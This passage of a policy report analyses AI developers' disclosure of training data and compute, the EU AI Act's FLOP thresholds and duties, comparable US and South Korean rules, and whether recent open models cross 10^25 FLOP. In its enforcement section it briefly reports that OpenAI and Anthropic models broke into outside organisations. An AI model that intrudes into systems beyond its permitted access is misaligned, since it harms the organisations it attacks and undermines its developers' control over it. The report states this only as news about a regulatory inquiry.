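Dalerci and colleagues also compared companies that had signed the Code of Practice with those that hadn't. Signatories' models averaged 27.6 points, and the other models averaged 26.3. But signing is itself a criterion worth two points, and without it the signatories would be slightly behind. Their models also scored lower on training data (45% against 51%) and on compute and energy (6% against 17%). This doesn't show that signing has no effect, since some of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, came out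 before the code existed.

### What people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measured disclosure weighted by downloads. It covered the 200 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in each week from June 2020 to August 2025, a total of 2,875 models that account for about half of all downloads. Paid annotators recorded whether each model's developer had disclosed the training data and whether others could obtain it. The table gives each category's share of downloads, and some downloads fall outside all three.

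| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

In 2025, for the first time, models with undisclosed data had more downloads than models with available data. This change is much larger and steadier than the one in the audits, but it may reflect a shift in the kinds of models people download rather than developers becoming more secretive. Text encoders such as BERT, a small Google model from 2018, fell from 77% of downloads in the early period to 33% by 2025.

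The shift away from encoders may explain much of the fall in data availability, but probably not all of it. If the share of models with available data stayed constant among encoders and among other models, the shift could account for the whole fall only if nearly every encoder had available data and only about one in ten other models did. The true rates are probably closer together.

The download figures also don't measure how good a disclosure is. A model counts as disclosed if its data is known and available, even if nobody has published the language mix. The figures include image and speech models, so they aren't a direct measure of what language-model developers disclose.

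### Possible reasons for the decline

Wan and colleagues, like Orr, suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, and they cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in one such case. Meta's change is consistent with this, since it stopped naming its sources with Llama 2, released in the same month that three authors sued over Llama 1. But Meta must have written much of the Llama 2 paper before the lawsuit, so it may have been anticipating legal trouble or had another reason. Lawsuits are also a poor explanation for missing chip counts, because a chip count doesn't show whose work a developer used.

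Competition could explain why developers withhold information about both data and compute. Google told the index's researchers that FLOP figures, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds models. Anthropic cited protecting proprietary information as its reason on 27 of the 100 indicators. These are the companies' own explanations, and both concern closed models. The argument is weaker for an open-weight model with a published token total, since anyone can already estimate its FLOP. Competitors might still want to know the number of chips and hours, which would show how efficiently the developer trains.

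DeepSeek may have had a different reason to stop naming its chips after V3. Export controls and reported pressure from Chinese authorities to use Huawei hardware both make the subject sensitive. None of the audits tested this explanation, and the omission itself isn't evidence of a motive.

A developer's customers may also affect how much it discloses. The index's three highest scorers, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, all sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know about a model's data and risks before building on it. Among the five open-weight developers, those that sell mainly to businesses all have high total scores, and the rest all have low ones. But the researchers also classify Amazon as selling mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39.

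Some of the decline may reflect companies putting less effort into answering. Stanford CRFM reports that 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could reveal information that wasn't already public. Companies with little to reveal may also be less willing to take part. Meta wrote its own report, so non-participation doesn't explain its low score.

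IBM's and Writer's gains show that lawsuits and competition don't force every company to disclose less. New laws could also lead companies to disclose more. Wan and colleagues expected the EU's public summaries to improve disclosure about training data from 2026, and many more summaries have appeared since August. But the EU template doesn't cover training compute or each language's share of the data, so companies could comply fully without publishing either.

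## What compute rules require developers to report, and to whom

Several governments now impose duties on developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute. The EU has the most detailed rules, and some developers must tell its AI Office how many FLOP they used in training. California, New York and South Korea use training compute to decide which developers a law covers, but they mostly require those developers to report on safety.

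### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act describes a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, without giving a number. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding on developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

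The 10²³ FLOP threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is outside the category even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and an unusually capable model trained with less compute than the threshold can still qualify.

The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because developers use roughly that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²². The Commission said the draft's examples included several models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, which it judged unrepresentative. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be above it.

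The guidelines support the threshold with estimates for eight unnamed models, ranging from 7.5×10²² to 6.5×10²³ FLOP. The model with the highest estimate has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which matches Llama 3.2 1B. The Commission calculated that estimate from GPU-hours, assuming 50% utilization. An estimate based on the model's parameter and token counts is only 6.6×10²² FLOP, about a tenth as much, which would put the model below the threshold.

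The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The Act presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. It then classes the model as one with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale effects on the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, is above the threshold, and DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, at about 3.3×10²⁴, is below it.

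The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

### Notification and rebuttal

A developer has to estimate its compute before it starts the main pretraining run, since it must reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate is below that, the developer must track its compute and notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

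In the notification, developers give the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and explain how they calculated it, including any approximations. They send it through EU SEND, a confidential document system described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

A developer can argue in its notification that the model does not present systemic risk despite its compute. The developer has to supply the evidence, including actual or forecast test results. The Commission also strongly advises it to include anything else relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples.

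The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold and how it compares with the most advanced models at the time. As those models improve, a developer just above 10²⁵ FLOP should find the presumption easier to rebut. Developers cannot rebut it by citing safety measures, because the Commission treats these as ways of managing a risk that the model still has.

The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and impose a fine.

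### What the compute total includes

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Testing the finished model, including simulated attacks |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
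| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a larger model from which the developer distils this one |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |
| | Research that helps only through what people learn from it |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The count for the 10²³ threshold includes only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, so generating synthetic data counts towards the higher threshold but not this one.

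If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. The guidelines don't explain how to divide that computation among several models trained on the same synthetic data, as DatologyAI's were.

Llama 3.2 3B shows how much the rule on existing weights can matter. Meta pruned it from Llama 3.1 8B, so the compute used to train the larger model would presumably count. That was about 7.2×10²³ FLOP, more than four times the 1.7×10²³ FLOP calculated from the small model's own parameters and training tokens. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the models whose outputs Meta used as targets. They don't mention the compute used to run those models, which seems to count under the general rule.

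In reinforcement learning, developers can leave out the computation used to train models that score answers, but the guidelines don't mention the computation used to run them. Chen and colleagues included the computation for running them in their account of Thomson Reuters's model.

Developers may estimate their compute from chips and hours, from the model's architecture, or in any other way. They must judge the estimate accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. With that margin, a model reported at between about 7.7×10²⁴ and 1.4×10²⁵ FLOP could be on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold.

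All operations count equally, whatever their numeric precision, so training in FP8 instead of BF16 doesn't lower the total. A developer that measures the operations its chips perform may need to subtract repeated calculations. If it discards and recalculates all intermediate results, the repeats make up about a quarter of the measured operations.

### Companies that modify a model

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains an open-weight model normally takes on a developer's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Few modifications come close to that threshold. For example, the Tülu 405B stage described earlier used about 1/80,000 of the original compute.

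If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and 3.3×10²² FLOP for one without.

Thomson Reuters's legal position could depend on which cutoff applies. The company used about 4.6×10²³ FLOP to train the larger Thomson model. The earlier estimate for the underlying Qwen model, 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP, is based on an assumed token total. It gives a cutoff of 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP, well above the company's total. But if nobody outside Alibaba could make a reasonable estimate, the cutoff would be 3.3×10²² FLOP, and Thomson Reuters would have used about 14 times that amount. A missing token count can therefore create legal duties for a company that didn't train the original model.

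Those duties cover only the modification, so the company documents its own training and data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must also notify the Commission.

The one-third rule doesn't apply when the original developer continues training its own model. The Commission treats everything after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model, so all 17 trillion tokens of Apertus 1.5 70B would count towards its total, including the 15 trillion from Apertus 1.

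### The Model Documentation Form

The AI Act requires two sets of documentation besides the public summary of training data. One is for the AI Office and national authorities, who receive it on request. The other, shorter set is for downstream developers, the companies that build products on the model. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, combines both sets in a Model Documentation Form that marks who may see each item.

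| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | Tokens, to two significant figures | Tokens, to one significant figure | Not included |
| Data provenance | Types of source, such as web crawling or user data | Types of source | Types of source |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | Description | Description | Not included |
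| Languages | Part of a general description of the data | Part of a general description | Not included |
| Training time and chips | Calendar days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range in months | Not included |
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours | Megawatt-hours | Not included |

The AI Office can get everything it needs for the consistency checks described earlier. Multiplying chip-days by 24 gives accelerator-hours, and the form also has a field for the number of parameters. A national authority gets much less. If it learns only that a model was trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP, it can't tell whether the model is above or below the threshold.

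Downstream developers receive none of the figures for tokens, compute, training time or energy. The only hardware information they get is what they need to run the model.

Even the AI Office may not get an energy figure. If a developer can't estimate its energy use because a cloud company or chip maker hasn't supplied the necessary information, the developer can state what is missing instead.

Developers don't have to publish any of the form, though the Code encourages them to consider publishing some or all of it. Developers that haven't signed the Code must still meet the Act's documentation requirements, but they can use another format.

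### The open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts many developers of open-weight models from preparing either set of documentation and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model under a free and open-source licence. Licences that allow only research or non-commercial use don't qualify, nor do those that require large companies to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama models don't appear to be exempt. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without such a limit.

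The developer also can't charge for the model, or offer it only on a website that makes users pay or shows them advertising. It can sell optional services, such as technical support or a premium version with more features.

Finally, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the guidelines, information about use includes the model's capabilities and limitations and the types of input and output it handles. The conditions don't mention training tokens, language shares, chips, hours or FLOP. A developer can therefore qualify as open-source even if all it discloses about the amount of training data is the broad size band in the public summary.

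The exemption ends when a model is classified as having systemic risk. This can happen after release, because further training by the developer adds to the compute count. The developer would then have to prepare the full documentation and notify the Commission, even though anyone can already download the weights. Developers whose models used less than 10²⁵ FLOP have no routine duty to report their compute, but they need to estimate it to know that they are exempt.

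### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order changes, withdraw models from the EU market and impose fines. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and that it now expects developers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. In practice, this check requires a compute estimate.

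Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the EU asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor use. In the second, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, targeting developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions.

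If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine. It can also fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering a company to change or withdraw a model, the Commission usually holds talks in which the company can offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding.

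In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, notes that legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to these incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and how they had changed their safety practices.

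None of these accounts mentions a fine or any questions about tokens, chips or FLOP. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups point out that the Act's strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the compute figures.

The thresholds don't appear to have changed since 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes, mentions no new compute threshold and still gives 10²³ FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025, so the 2026 date in Mayer Brown's summary doesn't appear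 to indicate a new version.

Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission won't require them to retrain those models. If information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover, the developer must disclose and justify the gap in its public summary and copyright policy.

### The United States and South Korea

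President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first US compute rule. It told companies to report to the Department of Commerce if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to describe their training plans, their security measures, who held the weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised a plan for quarterly reports.

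California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Unlike the EU's guidelines, the law doesn't mention synthetic data or set a margin of error. Llama 3.1 405B would have needed 2.6 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

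Before releasing a model above the threshold, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses, output types and supported languages. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their approach to managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments for each model.

Developers covered by SB 53 must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law does not require any of them to report a FLOP total.

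New York's RAISE Act is now similar to California's law. Developers must publish their safety approach and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it, and the March 2026 amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

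South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. To be covered by its safety duties, a system must reach a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute and also meet the implementing decree's criteria for how advanced the technology is and how widely it could affect people's lives, safety and rights. Developers of covered systems must identify and reduce risks, monitor for incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

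The EU is the only one of these jurisdictions that currently requires developers to report a FLOP total, and no rule in the table requires them to publish it.

| Rule | Compute threshold | What developers report | Recipient | What is public | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | Data, training time, compute and energy | AI Office and national authorities on request; a shorter version for downstream developers | Summary of training content | Exempt from the documentation if they meet the open-source conditions |
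| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | The same, plus a compute notification, risk assessments and serious incidents | AI Office, with documentation for the others as above | Summary of training content | No exemption |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological data | Training plans, security, who holds the weights, test results | Department of Commerce | Nothing required | No exemption |
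| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Safety incidents; for the largest developers, risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Report on each model; safety approach of the largest developers | No exemption |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety approach | No exemption |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus other conditions | Results of risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | No compute figure | No exemption |

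## Whether the disclosures are enough to apply compute thresholds

The EU's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Developers report their totals to the AI Office in confidence, so everyone else has to estimate them from published documents. Those documents are enough to tell whether most of the open models discussed so far are above or below the threshold. Several of the strongest 2026 releases are harder to classify, because they are close to the threshold or their documents omit a figure needed for the estimate.

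### Placing the models

The estimates below are 6 × active parameters × training tokens, except the one for gpt-oss-120b, which is based on chip-hours. Estimates from different methods can differ by up to a factor of two, so the table treats anything between 5×10²⁴ and 2×10²⁵ FLOP as too close to the threshold to classify.

| Model | Active parameters × tokens | Estimated FLOP | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
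| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10²⁵ | Clearly above |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion × 33 trillion | 9.7×10²⁴ | Too close to call |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion × 17 trillion | 7.1×10²⁴ | Too close to call |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion × 36 trillion | 6.9×10²⁴ | Too close to call |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion × 28.5 trillion | 6.8×10²⁴ | Too close to call |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion × 30.5 trillion | 5.9×10²⁴ | Too close to call |
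| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion × 36 trillion | 4.8×10²⁴ | Below, narrowly |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion × 40 trillion | 4.1×10²⁴ | Clearly below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10²⁴ | Clearly below |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million H100-hours at 40% | 3.0×10²⁴ | Clearly below |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion × 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10²⁴ | Clearly below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion × 32 trillion | 2.5×10²⁴ | Clearly below |
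| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion × 22 trillion | 2.2×10²⁴ | Below, if running its teacher doesn't count |
| OLMo 3 32B | 32 billion × about 6 trillion | 1.2×10²⁴ | Clearly below |
| BLOOM | 176 billion × 379 billion | 4.0×10²³ | Clearly below |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion × unknown | None | Impossible to say, probably above |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion × unknown | None | Impossible to say |
| Qwen3.8 | Unknown | None | Impossible to say |

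The only model clearly above the line dates from July 2024.

Even without a token total, the chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b are enough to conclude that its training compute was probably below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If its H100s had run at full BF16 speed for all 2.1 million hours, they would have performed 7.5×10²⁴ FLOP. In FP8, they could have reached the threshold only with at least 67% utilization, which is above the typical range. The hours may leave out some computation that counts toward the threshold, such as generating private synthetic data.

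*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens. For K2.5, Moonshot continued training the same base model on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, according to LLM Stats, a model comparison site. Someone who used only the newer figure would count about half of the training tokens.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold with only 3% more computation, and the formula leaves out attention. A rough calculation from the layer settings in *DeepSeek-V4* suggests that attention adds about 6% for texts of 4,096 tokens, the length at which DeepSeek began training. That would bring the total to 1.03×10²⁵ FLOP. But DeepSeek packs several documents into each training text and blocks attention between them, which could halve the added computation and leave the total almost exactly at the threshold.

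Post-training could easily determine whether the model crosses the compute threshold. DeepSeek fine-tuned separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, improved them with reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into one model. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's earlier R1 model. The same share for this model would give a total of about 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's guidelines exclude the compute used to train a larger teacher model, but it is unclear whether they also exclude the compute used to train specialists of the same size as the final model.

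A similar question arises for Llama 4 Maverick, whose teacher model was Behemoth. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, according to Meta's announcement, so running it once over Maverick's 22 trillion training tokens would take about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP. For most of the data, Meta reused outputs from Behemoth's own training, so much of that compute may fall under the exclusion.

Kimi K3 would reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. The model summary in Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters but no token total. Arxiviq's summary of the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, doesn't give a token total either. If Moonshot used as many tokens as it did for K2, K3 would be just below the threshold. If it used 33 trillion, the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, K3's training compute would be about 2×10²⁵ FLOP.

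GLM-5.3 shares its base model with GLM-5.2, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. If Zhipu built GLM-5.2 on GLM-5, it could have used up to about 3×10²⁴ FLOP after GLM-5's pretraining, almost half as much as the pretraining itself, and stayed below the threshold. Even the compute estimate for GLM-5 depends on how its developers count parameters. The architecture table in *GLM-5* leaves out the output layer, which would add about 2% to the estimate.

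### Apertus 1.5 70B

Apertus 1.5 is the best documented of the models near the threshold. Multiplying 6 by 70 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens gives 7.1×10²⁴ FLOP, 29% below the threshold. Crossing it would take another 6.8 trillion tokens.

Swiss AI's model card seems to include images and audio in its cumulative 17 trillion tokens. The EU summary gives the same number for text, which suggests that the image and audio tokens could be additional.

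If so, the summary's other size bands limit how much compute audio and images could add. The Swiss National AI Institute ticked the bands for 10,000 to 1 million hours of audio and 1 million to 1 billion images. At 40 tokens a second, a million hours of audio is 144 billion tokens, or about 6×10²² FLOP, which is very little compared with the threshold. Even a billion images would need to average about 6,700 tokens each to take the model over the threshold.

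The summary gives no amount for synthetic data. To make up the difference at 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a 70-billion-parameter model would have had to generate about 20 trillion synthetic tokens, ten times the size of the whole update. That total includes any tokens the developers discarded.

The chip-hours give a smaller margin. Apertus 1's main run took about 6 million hours at roughly a third of the chips' advertised speed, which comes to 7.1×10²⁴ FLOP. Adding all 2 million hours logged for Apertus 1.5 at the same speed brings the total to 9.5×10²⁴ FLOP. This total is probably too high, because the 2 million hours appear to include work on the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model's extra 2 trillion tokens would account for only about a third of those hours.

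Apertus 1.5 70B is therefore very probably below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Each additional 2 trillion tokens would add 8.4×10²³ FLOP, so a fourth update of that size would take the model past it.

The size bands in the EU summary could not have settled this case. The top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take 4.2×10²⁴ FLOP. Being in the top band is enough to show that a model exceeds the compute threshold only if the model has at least 167 billion active parameters. Llama 3.1 405B meets that condition, but Kimi K3 has too few active parameters.

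### What the confidential file adds

The AI Office can request token totals, chip-days, parameters and FLOP for models whose developers must keep full documentation. With these, it could calculate Kimi K3's compute in a few minutes. It could also ask Moonshot or DeepSeek how much compute each stage of post-training used, and decide whether the specialist models count toward the threshold.

Even then, the file might not show whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds the threshold. The guidelines let developers report an estimate they judge accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP for a model trained with nearly 1.3×10²⁵. The Commission can avoid this problem because it can designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities.

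For some models, the AI Office may have no documentation to request. *GLM-5 Scales Up*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Zhipu released GLM-5's weights under the permissive MIT licence. If GLM-5 was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP and meets the other conditions for the open-source exemption, Zhipu doesn't have to prepare the documentation that would show this. The Commission can still demand information, but it would have to suspect a problem first. The exemption therefore weakens oversight most for models just under the threshold, where errors matter most.

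### Checking self-reported figures

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, US and UK have all relied on compute figures from developers and that none of them has an independent technical way to check those figures. This is partly because a finished model's weights show how many parameters it has but not how many tokens it processed, and the logs belong to the developer or its cloud provider.

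A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilization in BF16, or about 3,250 chips running for 90 days and drawing 2.3 megawatts. Several kinds of records could help confirm a run of that size, and Ansari rates how close each is to practical use.

| Record | What it could confirm | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage data | Chip types and hours | Doesn't cover a developer's own cluster | Available now |
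| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job was AI training | Largely untested against deliberate disguise | Available now if the operator cooperates |
| Electricity metering | Rough size and length of a run | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing | Available now for rough checks |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who used the chips | Customers can split work between providers | Near-term |
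| Counters built into chips | Operations performed | Existing counters aren't tamper-proof | Needs research |

Billing data is the most useful of these, because it could confirm the hours that a developer reports. It can also set an upper limit on training compute without assuming a utilization rate. Even at the H100's full advertised FP8 speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1.4 million hours, so a developer with only 1 million H100-hours in total could not have reached the threshold. But billing data would not have helped with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on its own cluster.

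In research that Ansari cites, workload classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Power meters are less specific, because a climate simulation could use as much power as BLOOM's training, which averaged 150 kilowatts (about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day). Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

Chip counters would be the most direct evidence. The H100 already has some, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough to rely on.

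Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating any model whose test scores are unusually high for its reported compute. This could help find an undeclared training run, but it would also flag developers who had become more efficient. They recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, who could reveal training runs that no document mentions. They are cautious about the whole programme because it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the EU access to cloud companies' data, and the companies may refuse to share it in order to protect their clients.

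Some developers publish records that outsiders can check. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on two models called Metis-1.6, lists 806 data files containing 804,755,808,835 tokens. Each file has a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The report also gives the number of training steps, 219,280 for one model and 191,870 for the other.

These numbers are consistent with each other. Developers often choose batch sizes that are multiples of large powers of two. If the second model used 4,194,304 tokens per step (2²²) and the first used exactly seven-eighths of that, both would have processed 804,761,108,480 tokens, which is within two steps of one full pass through the data. A developer inventing figures could produce this match, but only deliberately.

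A stronger test is to rerun part of the training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six fully open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, and releases their data, code, logs and checkpoints from every stage. An outsider could start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded data and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. If the checkpoints were close together, this would take a small fraction of the original run's compute. But developers this open rarely train models near the threshold. K2-Horizon's largest model has 23 billion active parameters and would have to be trained on about 72 trillion tokens to reach it.

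### The dispute over compute as a measure

Checking a compute figure is worthwhile only if regulators can learn something useful from it. Erben and colleagues argue that they can, because developers can estimate compute before training starts, when no one can yet test the model, and outsiders can potentially verify it without seeing the model's design. They also argue that compute rises with cost, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford compliance. Heim, a co-author, had made a similar case with Koessler in 2024.

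The study's main evidence is an Epoch AI analysis of 231 language models, in which those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next token. Compute is less closely linked to practical abilities. It weakly predicts average scores across many tests, but it is a poor guide to any single ability. This seriously limits its use in a rule about risk, because a regulator may care much more about one ability, such as hacking, than about the average.

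Critics think the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to support a rule. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes Hooker's 2024 argument to this effect, which also holds that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training. A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve, since developers can get the same performance from less compute. Developers can also keep a model's training compute below a threshold without an equal loss of capability.

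The two DeepSeek-V4 models provide evidence for both sides. DeepSeek compared their base versions with V3.2, an older model with 37 billion active parameters. V3.2 builds on V3, so it took at least 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. V4-Flash took about a quarter less than that but scored higher on 17 of 24 tests. This supports the critics' point about algorithmic progress, although better data probably contributed too.

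V4-Pro took almost four times as much compute as V4-Flash and scored higher on 22 of the 24 tests. On FACTS Parametric, a test of factual knowledge, V4-Pro scored 62.6 and V4-Flash scored 33.9. Compute was therefore a good guide to which of two models from the same developer and period was better, but a much worse guide across generations.

GLM-5.3 is stronger evidence against relying on pretraining figures. In July 2026 Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on a general index of AI ability and GLM-5.2 scored 51.1, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 was level with Kimi K3 by 18 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has fewer than half as many active parameters as Kimi K3 and that Zhipu produced it only by fine-tuning GLM-5.2.

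This shows that an outsider who knows only the pretraining tokens can miss what made a model much more capable. It doesn't show that total training compute is a bad measure, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count towards the EU's threshold, and Zhipu may have used a lot of compute on them.

Computation after training is a bigger gap, because none of the thresholds includes it. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. DeepSeek's results suggest a more limited effect. When allowed to reason for longer, V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tests but still did worse on knowledge and on the hardest tasks for AI agents.

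Distillation also makes compute thresholds hard to apply. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026) reports that the Swiss developers of Apertus recently made 16 compact versions of it using distillation and quantization (storing weights with fewer bits). Leaving out the large model's training understates the compute behind the compact versions, but including it could assign the large model's full training compute to each of the 16.

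Erben and colleagues accept much of the criticism and recommend using compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. They propose raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP to keep the number manageable. Ansari also considers thresholds useful for screening, though not as a complete system. The practical disagreement is mostly about what regulators should do with models that screening misses.

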